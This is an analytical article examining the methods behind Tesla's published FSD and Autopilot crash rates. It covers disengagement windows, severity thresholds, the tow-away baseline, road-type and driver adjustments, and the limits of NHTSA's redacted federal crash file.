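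That correction is small, but it grows in proportion to the number of disengagements. If drivers disengaged once every 20 miles, about 20 crashes would be coincidental. Removing them would bring the factor back to 4.6, canceling the entire increase from the longer window. A count of crashes within 30 seconds is hard to interpret without a count of disengagements. According to Tesla's dashboard, disengagement rates have fallen, which should also reduce coincidental crashes from year to year.

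The average manual rate may be the wrong one to use, since drivers often switch a system off just as the driving gets harder. On Tesla's dashboard, manually driven cars with active safety features have 0.21 major collisions per million miles on highways and 0.76 on busier local roads. A driver who cancels the system at a highway exit moves to roads with more than three times the crash rate, so the formula should use the rate for those roads.

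Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 clips of drivers taking over from Level 2 systems and analyzed 6,206 of them. They excluded the other 62 percent because the driver was about to turn, change lanes, or stop at a light or sign, or because the context was unclear. FSD makes turns and stops by itself, so its drivers have fewer such reasons to take over. With simpler systems, though, many disengagements are probably weak evidence of how well the system was driving.

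A second way to correct for coincidence is to count both the crashes and the miles after disengagements as the system's. In the invented fleet, the result is still about 4.0, because the 5 million miles after disengagements are few compared with 1,000 million. Counting the crashes differently changes the result far more.

### How the severity threshold moves the rate

A severity threshold changes the crash count far more than the window does. Of every 1,000 crashes that US police record, about 180 involve an airbag deployment, based on NHTSA's 2021 data, and about 717 cause only property damage, based on the 2023 share that Tesla cites. Tesla also cites NHTSA's estimate that 60 percent of property-damage crashes and 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to police. At those rates, the 1,000 recorded crashes represent about 2,200 actual crashes, and an airbag-only count would include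 roughly one in twelve of them.

This does not by itself favour the system. If the same threshold applies to both kinds of driving, it removes crashes from both, and the comparison may hardly move. Tesla's dashboard allows a check with real numbers, for January to October 2025 in North America:

| Collisions counted | On FSD | Manual, with active safety | Miles per collision, FSD | Factor in FSD's favour |
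|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major only | 382 | 12,668 | 5.0 million | 2.5 |
| Major and minor | 1,535 | 51,284 | 1.2 million | 2.6 |

Adding minor collisions quadruples the FSD count and cuts the miles per collision by three-quarters. The factor between FSD and the comparison driving barely changes, because about a quarter of collisions are major in both kinds of driving. With or without minor collisions, the factor combines all roads, so FSD's larger share of highway miles still makes FSD look better.

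The threshold thus largely determines the headline figure of "one major collision per 5 million miles", but not the comparison with other Teslas. It would distort that comparison only if the two sides used different thresholds, or if it excluded a kind of crash that the system handles unusually well or badly.

An airbag threshold misses many crashes with pedestrians and cyclists, because hitting one often doesn't deploy an airbag. If the invented fleet's 1,000 crashes are all airbag crashes, it might also have 40 strikes of pedestrians and cyclists without an airbag, 20 with the system engaged and 20 in manual driving. Under the five-second rule, the system then has 200 crashes and manual driving has 840, so the system looks 4.2 times safer rather than 4.6. These strikes add only 4 percent to the fleet's crashes, but they lower the factor because the system is no better than the driver at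 avoiding them. Tesla's minor category doesn't capture these strikes either, because hitting a person hardly changes the car's speed.

The severity threshold can also affect whether a crash rate appears to rise or fall. According to Tesla's dashboard, FSD's rate of major collisions on highways rose by 17 percent from 2024 to 2025, while its rate of minor ones fell by 6 percent. Neither change is statistically significant, and the 2024 data include only 29 major highway collisions. But a company or a critic could still choose the threshold that shows the trend they prefer.

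Tesla's January 2023 revision of its old Autopilot figures had a similar effect. It removed events without a deployment and made other corrections. In the figures Goodall recovered, the drop in Autopilot's crash rate between the third quarter of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020 was 4 percent before the revision and 24 percent after it. Tesla did not separate the effects of its corrections, so the threshold may account for only some of that difference.

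A high threshold also leaves fewer crashes to count, which makes the rate less precise. On arterial roads, FSD had 29 major collisions, and Tesla's 95 percent confidence interval for the rate is 0.10 to 0.21 per million miles, with the upper end about twice the lower. For the 117 minor collisions on the same roads, the interval is 0.48 to 0.70. An airbag count is harder to dispute because cars record deployments reliably, but detecting a change in the rate takes longer.

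### How long after disengagement crashes happen

The effect of a five-second window depends on how crashes are distributed over the 30 seconds after a disengagement. No public source appears to give that distribution for any fleet. Tesla must be able to work it out, at least for the crashes it reports, because it has to apply both windows. In a letter on Senator Markey's website, the two senators who asked NHTSA about Tesla's window requested a reply by 6 July 2026, but NHTSA does not appear to have published one.

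The closest thing to direct data is NHTSA's group of 55 Autopilot crashes after accidental steering overrides, of which 43 happened within five seconds and 12 later. If the invented fleet had the same proportions, it would have about eight later crashes in addition to its 30 within five seconds, and its factor would fall from 4.6 to 4.3 under a 30-second window.

This effect is milder than in either invented case, but the 55 crashes are unusual. With nobody steering, the car was likely to leave its lane quickly, whereas a driver who takes over in the middle of a badly chosen turn may take longer to crash. All 55 involved Autopilot, and most happened before FSD was widely available.

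Wang and Zhou's clips also show danger soon after disengagement, in events that mostly did not end in a crash. They looked at 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5 percent of these, the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) was lowest in the five seconds after disengagement rather than the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

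In Wang and Zhou's clips, the danger often peaked just after the human took over. This supports having a window and suggests that five seconds covers the worst of a rear-end conflict. But the clips end ten seconds after disengagement, so they don't cover the last 20 seconds of NHTSA's window. Wang and Zhou also left out turns and lane changes, where the danger may last longer. The recordings came from people running comma.ai's software, either to drive the car or to log the car's own system, and these drivers may be more practised than the average owner.

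Subtracting Tesla's count from the federal one gives no usable estimate of the crashes Tesla leaves out, because each count includes crashes that the other doesn't. Motorhead found 950 Tesla driver-assistance crashes with an airbag deployment in the federal data for January to September 2026, and its growth figures imply about 350 for the same months of 2025. Tesla's dashboard lists 322 major FSD collisions for those months of 2025. The difference of about 30 can't be the number of crashes in which the system was last active between five and 30 seconds before impact. The federal count should also include Autopilot, older FSD hardware and airbags in other vehicles, which ought to make it much larger. Tesla's count includes Canada and crashes in which only a pretensioner fired.

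### When the five-second rule matters

Even without the distribution, we can calculate how many crashes the five-second rule would have to leave out to change the conclusion. The table below does this for each type of road, using the dashboard's 2025 figures for FSD and for manually driven Teslas with active safety features. The last column is the number of major collisions now in the manual count that would have to have happened between five and 30 seconds after a disengagement for the two rates to be equal.

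| Road class | Major collisions on FSD | Factor in FSD's favour | Extra crashes needed to cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 142 | 1.8 | 104 |
| Arterial | 29 | 3.2 | 59 |
| Urban collector | 162 | 2.0 | 151 |
| Local access | 49 | 1.7 | 32 |

To erase FSD's advantage, the missing crashes would have to be nearly three-quarters as numerous as those Tesla already counts on highways, and twice as numerous on arterial roads. If the proportions in NHTSA's 55 crashes held for FSD, the longer window would add at most 28 percent, or about 40 crashes on highways and 14 on local streets. It would add that many only if every collision in Tesla's FSD count had come after a disengagement. FSD's advantage would then shrink to a factor of about 1.4 on highways and 1.3 on local streets.

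The window therefore probably doesn't explain all of FSD's advantage over manually driven Teslas, though it could explain a good part of it. It matters less in the comparison with the estimated US average, where the published advantage is much larger and errors in the average are a bigger concern.

The five-second rule makes little difference when drivers leave the system on until the last moment, as most did in the Autopilot crashes that NHTSA studied. It makes a large difference when a system often hands back control early and in a bad position, or when drivers often believe that it is still steering. The rule deserves the most suspicion on local streets, where FSD's margin is thinnest and 32 crashes in ten months would be enough to remove it.

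## Comparing the published rate with other driving

In Tesla's February 2026 figures, FSD's crash rate is 8.0 times better than the average US driver's, but only 2.4 times better than that of manually driven Teslas with active safety features. Tesla has to calculate the US average from federal data that agencies collected for other purposes.

### How Tesla estimates the US average

Tesla describes the calculation on its FSD safety page. It has five steps:

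1. Take the miles that all vehicles in the country drove in a year, as the Federal Highway Administration estimates them.
2. Choose a federal crash database. Tesla chose the Crash Investigation Sampling System (CISS), NHTSA's sample of police-reported crashes in which a tow truck removed at least one passenger vehicle.
3. Divide the miles by the estimated number of vehicles involved in such crashes.
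4. Split the result into highways and other roads. The federal sources have no breakdown that matches Tesla's, so Tesla applies the proportions it sees in its own manually driven cars.
5. Estimate minor collisions by applying the ratio of minor to major collisions in those same cars.

Drive Tesla Canada reported the February inputs to step 3, nearly 5 million vehicles over about 3.3 trillion miles:

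3.3 trillion ÷ 5 million = 660,000 miles per major collision.

Tesla defends steps 4 and 5 by noting that it has more than three million cars in the US, with some in every state. A fleet that large can still differ from the US fleet as a whole, for example if its cars are newer.

Steps 4 and 5 also mean that the claims for highways, other roads and minor collisions aren't independent of one another. The November 2025 page gave FSD 8.9 million miles per major collision on highways, manually driven Teslas with active safety features 5 million, and the US average 1.5 million. FSD's advantage over the US average is therefore the product of two factors:

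8.9 ÷ 1.5 = (8.9 ÷ 5.0) × (5.0 ÷ 1.5) = 1.8 × 3.3 = 5.9

The factor of 1.8 comes from comparing FSD with other Teslas, and the factor of 3.3 comes from comparing other Teslas with the US average. Tesla's method makes the 3.3 roughly the same for every kind of road and for minor collisions. An error in the US average therefore affects every "times safer" claim that uses it.

Step 3 has two smaller flaws with opposite effects. The crash count seems to include every vehicle in a tow-away crash, even those that were driven away, which makes the average driver look worse. The mileage includes heavy trucks and motorcycles, but the sample includes only crashes in which a passenger vehicle was towed, which makes the average driver look better.

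### Tow-aways in place of airbag crashes

Tesla chose the tow-away sample as the closest match to its own major collisions, but many cars need a tow after crashes in which no airbag deploys. The car in the earlier example, which scrapes a guardrail and breaks a wheel, would count towards the US average, while the same crash in a Tesla wouldn't count as a major collision.

This mismatch favours Tesla. The company used to claim that drivers using FSD or Autopilot went ten times as far between crashes as the average driver. For the second quarter of 2025, it reported one crash per 6.69 million miles with Autopilot, against a US average of one per 702,000 miles, according to Electrek's *Tesla’s own data confirms Autopilot safety regressed in 2025* (2025). Marco Benedetti, a University of Michigan researcher and former NHTSA statistician, redid the comparison for Reuters using airbag crashes on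 both sides, which the federal data allowed, and the factor of ten fell to about three. Two other researchers checked his work and agreed.

Tesla still uses tow-away crashes. If the same correction applies to its current figures, the US average rises from 660,000 miles per major collision to roughly 2 million, and FSD's distance per major collision falls from 8.0 times that average to about 2.7 times. Manually driven Teslas, at 2.2 million miles, would then have major collisions about as often as the average US vehicle.

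That is surprising for cars that are newer and better equipped than average, so the correction may go too far. Tesla also counts some collisions as major when only a seat-belt pretensioner fired, and an airbag count leaves these out. Tesla presents its early cars without active safety features as the best stand-in for the average vehicle, yet they had one major collision per 855,000 miles, more than twice the corrected US rate.

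### Crashes that police never hear about

A Tesla can report its own airbag deployment whether or not anyone calls the police, while the federal sample includes only crashes that police recorded. Tesla lists unreported crashes among the limits of its estimate, but the calculation it describes does not correct for them.

Leaving out unreported crashes makes the average driver look safer, which works against Tesla in the comparison. NHTSA estimates that 60 percent of property-damage crashes and 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported. If those rates applied fully here, the true number of property-damage crashes would be 2.5 times the recorded number, and the true number of injury crashes about 1.5 times. But the estimates include crashes as minor as a scraped bumper, and a crash that needs a tow truck is much more likely to be reported to the police, so the right correction for tow-away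 crashes is probably far below 2.5. Tesla offers no estimate.

### Vehicle age and equipment

The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average US vehicle is 12.8, according to S&P Global Mobility figures that Reuters cited. Older cars often lack automatic emergency braking and blind-spot monitoring, which most carmakers have since added. All ten safety researchers who discussed the age gap with Reuters said it skews the comparison in Tesla's favour.

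The size of the effect depends on the kind of crash. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI) found in March 2026 that cars with automatic emergency braking alone had 13 percent lower rates of insurance claims for property damage, according to Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026). The effect can be much larger for rear-end crashes. Nissan Rogues with forward collision warning and emergency braking had 49 percent fewer of these than Rogues without those features, according to Edmunds' *IIHS finds automation does little to make your car safer*. Neither figure is specific to airbag crashes.

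Comparing FSD with manually driven Teslas removes most of this problem. But on Tesla's European dashboard, the FSD figures cover only Hardware 4 cars, while the manual figures appear to cover every Tesla with active safety features, whatever its age. If newer Teslas are safer than older ones, this comparison makes FSD look safer than it is. Tesla could settle the question by publishing the manual rate for Hardware 4 cars alone.

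Tesla also uses the US average to estimate how many lives FSD could save. It says FSD could prevent more than 32,000 deaths a year, 87 percent of the 36,640 US road deaths that NHTSA estimates for 2025. Reuters found that the estimate assumes FSD-equipped Teslas would replace every vehicle, including freight trucks and motorcycles.

### Road type

Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, worked out how much of Autopilot's apparent advantage came from its heavier use on highways. He used Tesla's quarterly figures for July 2018 to March 2021, as they stood before the 2023 revision, and needed two facts that Tesla hadn't published.

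Goodall first adjusted for where people drove. In an MIT study of 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot, 93 percent of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of 55 mph or more, compared with 30 percent of manual miles. Goodall treated roads with those limits as freeways.

He also needed to know how much more often cars crash on other roads than on freeways, so he used a federal project that recorded about 3,500 volunteers driving their own cars between 2012 and 2014. After he weighted the drivers to match the ages of US licence holders, they had 386 serious or police-reportable crashes per 100 million miles on freeways and 776 elsewhere, or 2.01 times as many. They did 28 percent of their driving on freeways.

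In the first quarter of 2021, Tesla reported 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles on Autopilot. Goodall first found the freeway rate that would produce this figure:

Freeway rate = 23.9 ÷ (0.93 + 0.07 × 2.01) = 22.3

The rate on other roads is 2.01 times as high, or 44.9. He then recalculated the overall rate as if Autopilot drivers used freeways as much as the volunteers did:

0.28 × 22.3 + 0.72 × 44.9 = 38.6

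He adjusted manual driving in the same way. All figures in the table are crashes per 100 million miles.

| Quarter | Autopilot, published | Autopilot, adjusted | Manual with active safety, published | Manual with active safety, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2018 | 29.9 | 48.4 | 52.1 | 52.8 |
| Q2 2019 | 30.6 | 49.4 | 45.7 | 46.3 |
| Q4 2019 | 32.6 | 52.6 | 47.6 | 48.3 |
| Q1 2021 | 23.9 | 38.6 | 48.8 | 49.5 |
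| Average of all 11 quarters | 27.6 | 44.6 | 48.7 | 49.4 |

Autopilot's crash rate was 43 percent lower than that of manual driving before the adjustment and 10 percent lower after it. In two of the quarters shown, the adjusted Autopilot rate was higher than the manual rate.

The remaining 10 percent difference depends on uncertain assumptions. The MIT cars drove mostly around Boston, and some roads with a 55 mph limit aren't freeways. Goodall also had to assume that the ratio of 2.01 held for Teslas. On Tesla's dashboard for 2025, manually driven Teslas with active safety features had 3.5 times as many major collisions per mile off the highway as on it, and did 46 percent of their driving on highways. Using those two numbers in Goodall's formula makes Autopilot's rate about 14 percent higher than the manual one. This calculation mixes data from different years, so it is better evidence of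 how uncertain the comparison is than of how safe Autopilot is.

The dashboard allows a better adjustment for FSD because Tesla gives collisions and miles for each type of road. If manually driven Teslas had covered the same miles on each type of road as FSD, they would have had about 752 major collisions, compared with 382 for FSD. The adjustment lowers FSD's factor from 2.5 to 2.0.

### Drivers

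Goodall also adjusted for age. In a 2018 survey of 424 Tesla owners, 47.5 percent were between 55 and 74, compared with 27 percent of US licence holders, and fewer than 1 percent were under 25, compared with 12 percent. Drivers under 25 crash nearly three times as often per mile as those aged 40 to 54. Adjusting Tesla crash rates to the national age mix raised them by about 11 percent. Goodall used the same driver ages for Autopilot and manual driving, so the adjustment affects comparisons with the national average but not comparisons between the two. Tesla's customers have probably changed since 2018.

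Koopman notes that Tesla owners who use FSD may also differ from those who don't. He divided the 6.4 billion miles Tesla had reported for FSD by the roughly 2.9 million US cars equipped with it and got only about 2,200 miles per car over its lifetime. FSD's miles may therefore come from a minority of owners, who may be older, richer or living where the roads are better. These differences would probably favour FSD, but Tesla publishes no driver data that would help measure the effect.

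### Switching off when the road gets hard

Some miles are harder to drive than others, even on the same type of road. Goodall notes that drivers often turn Autopilot off to change lanes or prepare for an exit, when crashes are more likely. Koopman cites reports that FSD turns off in sun glare, which also makes driving harder for people. If people take over for the harder miles, crashes on those miles count toward the manual rate.

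This can make a system look safer even when it is no safer at all. Suppose people drive 1,000 million highway miles, of which 900 million are easy and 100 million hard. Whoever or whatever is driving, there are 0.1 crashes per million easy miles and one per million hard miles. Drivers use the system for half of all their miles, but for only 10 million of the hard ones:

- **System:** 490 million easy miles and 10 million hard miles, with 49 + 10 = 59 crashes.
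- **Manual:** 410 million easy miles and 90 million hard miles, with 41 + 90 = 131 crashes.

The system looks 2.2 times as safe in this extreme case, where hard miles are ten times as dangerous as easy ones and drivers take over for nine-tenths of the hard miles. But FSD's measured advantage on highways is only a factor of 1.8, so a weaker tendency to use the system on easier miles could explain much of it.

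Tesla tells European regulators on the dashboard that its fleet comparisons don't control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the complexity of the driving, and that drivers' choices about when to use FSD could affect the results. It asks readers to treat the results as observed associations, not as estimates of FSD's effect. On its FSD safety page for the public, Tesla says some limitations could push the US average up or down, but calls the safety benefit "clear and undeniable".

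### Koopman's verdict on the November 2025 report

Koopman concluded that the report's problems were too pervasive for it to support any useful conclusion about FSD's safety. He wrote that a fair comparison might or might not show that FSD is more dangerous than manual driving. He gave Tesla credit for separating highways from other roads and for acknowledging that the average US car is more than 12 years old. Tesla did not correct the tow-away mismatch.

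Koopman's case is weaker where he compares Tesla's baseline, in which the US crash rate is about three times as high off the highway as on it, with NHTSA's finding that death rates are 1.92 times as high on rural roads. Rural roads and highways are different categories, and high speeds make crashes deadlier without necessarily making them more frequent.

His verdict applies better to the "seven times" claim than to the dashboard, which Tesla released later. The dashboard's main comparison is with other Teslas, by type of road, and it uses the same definition of a crash for both groups. His points about drivers and easy miles still apply to that comparison.

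Tesla's European results are still too sparse to add much to the comparison. In July 2026 Tesla reported no major collisions in 41.9 million kilometres (26 million miles) of highway driving on FSD, according to IT之家's *特斯拉公布欧洲FSD最新安全数据* (2026). Manually driven Teslas would have had about three over the same distance at their 2025 rate on European highways.

### A matched comparison for Waymo

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, has shown what a better comparison rate requires. It studied Waymo's driverless cars in four cities. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute describes how its researchers matched the two sides:

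1. They collected the crash reports that ADS companies had sent NHTSA from 2021 to 2024 and removed hundreds of duplicates.
2. They removed reports in which the automation was off, the car wasn't on a public road or no real crash took place. This eliminated about a quarter of the reported crashes.
3. They estimated which of the remaining 736 crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. An airbag deployment always qualified, while a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene usually didn't. Only 22 percent of the crashes passed.
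4. They compared Waymo's crashes with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same places over the same period.

Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68 percent lower than human drivers'. The rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix, 35 percent lower in San Francisco, and 4 percent higher in Austin, where there were few crashes to count.

IIHS accounted for unreported crashes by removing minor crashes from Waymo's count. The comparison is still biased against Waymo, because people also fail to report some crashes that they should. Step 3 depends on the researchers' judgement, but the direction of its effect is clear, because comparing all the ADS crashes with police records would have made the cars look several times worse.

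Comparisons of Tesla's collision rates also need to match by place. Manually driven Teslas with active safety features have 0.117 major collisions per million highway miles in Europe and 0.213 in North America. This gap is as large as the difference between FSD and manual driving on North American highways.

### Independent studies of Level 2 systems

No independent researcher appears to have published a crash rate in 2025 or 2026 for a consumer Level 2 system in use. Police records don't show whether a system was on, as Goodall noted in 2024, and only manufacturers know how many miles drivers cover with it. The 2026 HLDI study looked at the features fitted to cars. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* reports that the biggest additional reductions in claims came from front emergency braking that detects pedestrians and from automatic braking in reverse. Automatic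 braking in reverse prevents many low-speed parking crashes, which rarely add to a count of airbag deployments.

The best independent evidence on Level 2 is slightly older. IIHS (2024) reported little sign that partial automation prevents crashes, based on its own study and an earlier HLDI study of the same BMW and Nissan models. IIHS's president described the technology as a convenience, like power windows and heated seats. Edmunds reported that the BMW and Mini cars in HLDI's study with emergency braking and adaptive cruise control had 25 percent fewer property-damage liability claims. Adding lane centring, which makes the car Level 2, barely changed that reduction.

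Most insurance claims are for low-speed bumps, so claims data could hide a benefit on highways. Jessica Cicchino of IIHS therefore examined police-reported crashes in 17 states from 2013 to 2022, according to Automotive Fleet. She counted only the types of crash that a Level 2 system might prevent, and separated limited-access highways from other roads. Nissan Rogues with Level 2 had lower crash rates on highways than those with simpler features, but their rates were also lower on roads with limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers would seldom use the system. Other differences between the cars or their drivers may explain the lower rates.

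These studies count all of a car's crashes, which avoids the problem of drivers choosing easy miles for the system. But counting every crash also makes a benefit harder to detect. If drivers used a Level 2 system for a fifth of their miles and it halved their crashes there, their total would fall by about a tenth, and by less if those miles were on highways, where they already had few crashes. The BMW and Nissan systems were also much simpler than FSD, so we can't tell from these results whether FSD is safer than manual driving.

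## The federal crash file and what it can check

Outsiders need a second record of the same crashes to check a manufacturer's crash rate. The obvious candidate is the federal crash file, which NHTSA compiles from General Order reports and updates monthly. It lists crashes but not miles driven, so outsiders can use it to check only the crash count in that rate.

### What one row contains

The file comes as three spreadsheets, covering Level 2 crashes, ADS crashes, and crashes where the company didn't report which kind of system was on. They start on 16 June 2025, when the current version of the order took effect. NHTSA keeps older reports in an archive, so a crash count for all of 2025 has to combine the archive with the current spreadsheets.

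Each row is one version of one company's report about one crash. These fields matter most:

| Field | What it contains | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Report ID and version | NHTSA's number for the report, and a number for each update | Every update adds a row |
| Same Incident ID | A number linking reports about the same crash | Can be missing or wrong if the car's identification number is |
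| Engagement status | Whether the system was on, and whether the company has verified it | Being on at any point in the last 30 seconds is enough |
| Highest injury alleged | The worst injury to anyone in the crash | One value, however many people were hurt |
| Airbags | Whether an airbag deployed in any vehicle involved | It may not have been in the Level 2 car |
| Source | How the company learned of the crash | Depends heavily on the company's telematics |
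| Narrative | The company's description of the crash | Companies can have it redacted |

NHTSA generates the identifying numbers itself and reproduces nearly everything else as the company submitted it. For privacy, it removes the day of the crash and the last six characters of the vehicle identification number.

### Redaction

A company can ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the version of the system, whether the car was within the conditions the system was designed for, and the narrative. The agency withholds them until its chief counsel rules on the request. A redaction therefore means only that the company asked for confidentiality, as NHTSA's *SGO 2021-01 Data Element Definitions* explains for the version fields.

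Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hit record 207 in a single month* (2026) counted 3,763 Tesla crashes in the federal file and found that Tesla had redacted the narrative in 99.9 percent of them. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redacted essentially none of theirs. Tesla has argued to regulators that publishing the data would harm it financially.

Tesla also redacts the software version, so readers can't separate FSD crashes from Autopilot crashes. That alone prevents them from checking Tesla's published rate exactly, because the rate covers only FSD. Koopman lists the redactions among his reasons for distrusting the rate.

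Tesla's robotaxi reports, which belong in the ADS spreadsheet, show how much a narrative can change the meaning of a row. Motorhead found five crashes in which a remote operator was driving the car, although Tesla had marked the system "verified engaged" in each. In two of them, Tesla mentioned the remote operator only in the narrative, not in the field for the driver.

Journalists have partly worked around the redactions. Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* describes how the site uses the fields that Tesla leaves public, such as the city, month, car model, speed and time, to find each crash in local news. Electrek converts the time from UTC, compares it with the time police gave, and checks that no other crash that month fits. By 15 October 2026 the page listed nine fatal crashes matched this way, all of which news reports had described without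 mentioning Autopilot or FSD.

The matches are good evidence that a Level 2 system was on at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash, but weaker evidence about what it did. In July 2026 a Tesla turning left in Maryland failed to yield to a motorcycle, and three people died. Tesla reported the system as verified engaged and the car's speed as 20 mph (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla's record month*). Electrek treats a turn at an intersection as a sign of FSD, because Autopilot didn't make such turns. But a driver who had cancelled Autopilot 15 seconds before the crash and turned the wheel herself could produce the same entries. The narrative might show which happened.

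NHTSA receives the full reports, but these details are redacted in the public versions. The agency said in 2026 that it would keep reviewing the redactions to see whether it could release more.

### Rows, crashes and deaths

Counting rows in the federal file overstates the number of crashes because some report IDs appear more than once. In *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4*, Palit, Kumarasamy and Osman (2025) started with 2,703 rows of Level 2 and ADS reports from 2021 to July 2024. Removing repeated report IDs and cleaning the data left 2,380 rows, 12 percent fewer.

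This method would still count some crashes twice. If a carmaker and its software supplier both reported a crash, as the order once required, their reports have different IDs and are linked only by the Same Incident ID. NHTSA now usually asks for one report per crash, so this mainly affects the archived data.

Some crashes are also in the wrong spreadsheet because, under earlier versions of the order, companies sometimes classified a Level 2 system as an ADS, or the reverse. NHTSA is working with them to correct this. The agency's charts now sort crashes by the system engaged and leave out those where the company entered "unknown", so a total from the charts can be lower than one from the spreadsheets.

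Missing injury data is a bigger problem. When NHTSA published its first data in June 2022, it had injury information for only 98 Level 2 crashes, 11 of which involved an alleged serious injury or death. That 11 percent share can't be applied to all Level 2 crashes, because companies may be more likely to learn about injuries when they are severe. Electrek found that Tesla still lists the severity of the vast majority of its crashes as unknown.

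Deaths are also easy to undercount, because adding up fatal reports gives the number of fatal crashes rather than the number of people killed. Tesla filed four fatal reports for July 2026, and Lambert counted seven deaths in them. The Maryland report gives its worst injury as "fatality", a single value, although three people died.

The newest months are always incomplete. Electrek's count of Tesla crashes in May 2026 rose from about 68 to 207 when it added the next data release, which made it Tesla's highest monthly total until then. Anyone who plots the file up to its last month will usually see a fall in crashes that isn't real.

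### The counts, and the break in June 2025

Tesla accounts for about 85 percent of Level 2 crashes in the file. Electrek reported 3,763 Tesla crashes from the release available in July 2026, which implies about 660 for all other companies combined. Ford had filed 35 reports by December 2025, and the NTSB found that most carmakers had filed fewer than 32.

Even Tesla's total varies by source. The NTSB counted 2,439 Tesla reports up to December 2025, while Electrek's figures imply about 2,940 crashes up to the end of that year. Electrek used a later release and included crashes going back to 2019, so late reports probably explain much of the difference.

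Electrek also compared the first half of each year:

| January to June | Tesla Level 2 crashes |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 180 |
| 2023 | 261 |
| 2024 | 269 |
| 2025 | 476 |
| 2026 | 826, incomplete |

The published increase from 2025 to 2026 is 73 percent, but the true increase is larger. By September, Lambert's count for June alone was 209 crashes. If the July release included about 68 crashes for June, as many as had been counted for May a month earlier, the updated half-year total would be about 970, double the figure for 2025. July set another record, with 236 crashes.

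The table's figures for 2025 and 2026 also aren't directly comparable. Until 16 June 2025, a Level 2 crash had to be reported if a vehicle was towed away, even if nothing else about the crash was serious. The 2025 figure includes such crashes, and the 2026 figure shouldn't. If a tow-away was the only reason for reporting a tenth of the 476 crashes in 2025, the comparable 2025 figure would be about 428, and the increase would be about 125 percent instead of about 100.

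The break probably matters less for Tesla than for other carmakers. Tesla's telematics mostly report crashes in which an airbag or another restraint fired, so Tesla never learned of many tow-aways in which none did. A company that relies on customer reports is more likely to hear about a crash because a car was towed. The file has no column for the reporting trigger, so nobody can remove the tow-aways exactly. The best approach is to compare only crashes with a trigger that applied both before and after the break, such as an airbag deployment.

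### The missing miles

By December 2025 Tesla had filed about 70 times as many crash reports as Ford, but these counts don't show which company's system is safer. Ford's system, BlueCruise, would have the higher rate of reported crashes if it had covered less than about a seventieth of Tesla's miles. Ford's count is also less complete, because its cars seldom send the company crash data.

The same problem affects a single company's trend. Tesla drivers covered over 1.3 billion miles on FSD in the third quarter of 2025, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Safety Report* (2025). In early 2026 Drive Tesla Canada reported more than 20 million miles a day, nearly 30 percent more than a few months before. The earlier rate implies about 1.4 billion miles for the last quarter of 2025. If the 4.4 billion miles in Tesla's February 2026 figures cover calendar 2025, about 1.7 billion of them fell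 in the first half of the year.

At 20 million miles a day, the total for the first half of 2026 is 3.6 billion miles, about 2.1 times the earlier total. Tesla's crashes in the file also about doubled. The record counts are therefore consistent with a nearly unchanged crash rate, but they don't establish one because they include Autopilot crashes, while the mileage excludes Autopilot driving.

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a common mistake with AI systems already in use, in which people treat records collected for monitoring as a test of performance. A company whose cars drive more miles has more chances to crash, so a crash count reflects both how the system behaves and how much it is used. The paper adds that the company usually has the best data on exposure and also an interest in the result. This fits Tesla, which publishes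 FSD's mileage but not the data behind it.

In 2017, after investigating the death of a Tesla driver whose car hit a truck near Williston, Florida, while on Autopilot, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA set a standard reporting format and require manufacturers to report incidents, crashes and the miles driven with such systems on (recommendation H-17-40). The General Order, issued four years later, required manufacturers to report crashes but not miles.

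In May 2026, NHTSA declined to add mileage to its crash-reporting order, partly because of the extra work. It wrote that the order is "not currently a program designed to support normalized, 'apples-to-apples' comparison scorecards".

This is a reasonable position for finding defects. The argument about extra work is less convincing. If each of the roughly 43 companies that report Level 2 crashes took two hours a month to supply one mileage figure, this would add about 1,000 hours a year, or 5 percent of the 19,208 hours the whole programme takes now. Some companies might need longer, since they may not record when their systems are on.

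Comparing the companies would require mileage split at least between highways and other roads, not just a single total. Even then, manufacturers that detect few of their crashes would look safer than they are.

### Checking Tesla's figures against the file

Tesla's figures can still be checked against the federal file in one respect, the number of major collisions. Tesla publishes FSD's miles and its rate of major collisions, which together give that number, and most of those collisions should also be in the federal file. In the February 2026 figures, 4.4 billion miles at one major collision per 5.3 million miles give about 830 collisions in twelve months.

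The best comparison would be with Tesla's Level 2 reports of airbag deployments in the same twelve months. No full-year count seems to be available, but Motorhead's count for January to September 2026, and the growth rates it gives, allow a comparison of those nine months in 2025 and 2026. The mileage estimates above give about 3.0 billion FSD miles for the 2025 period. For 2026, the calculation uses 20 million miles a day and assumes the rate stayed at one major collision per 5.3 million miles.

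| Period | Major collisions implied by Tesla's figures | Tesla Level 2 crashes in the federal file |
|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | 830 | 1,043, with any trigger |
| January to September 2025 | about 570 | about 350 with an airbag deployment |
| January to September 2026 | about 1,030 | 950 with an airbag deployment |

The numbers are of the same order of magnitude, so Tesla's published rate isn't wildly out of line with what it reports to NHTSA. But the file's airbag counts are lower than Tesla's own, even though the file covers a longer period and includes Autopilot crashes and airbags in other vehicles, which should make its counts higher. Canadian crashes, collisions in which only a seat-belt pretensioner fired, and late or missing reports all lower the file's counts relative to Tesla's.

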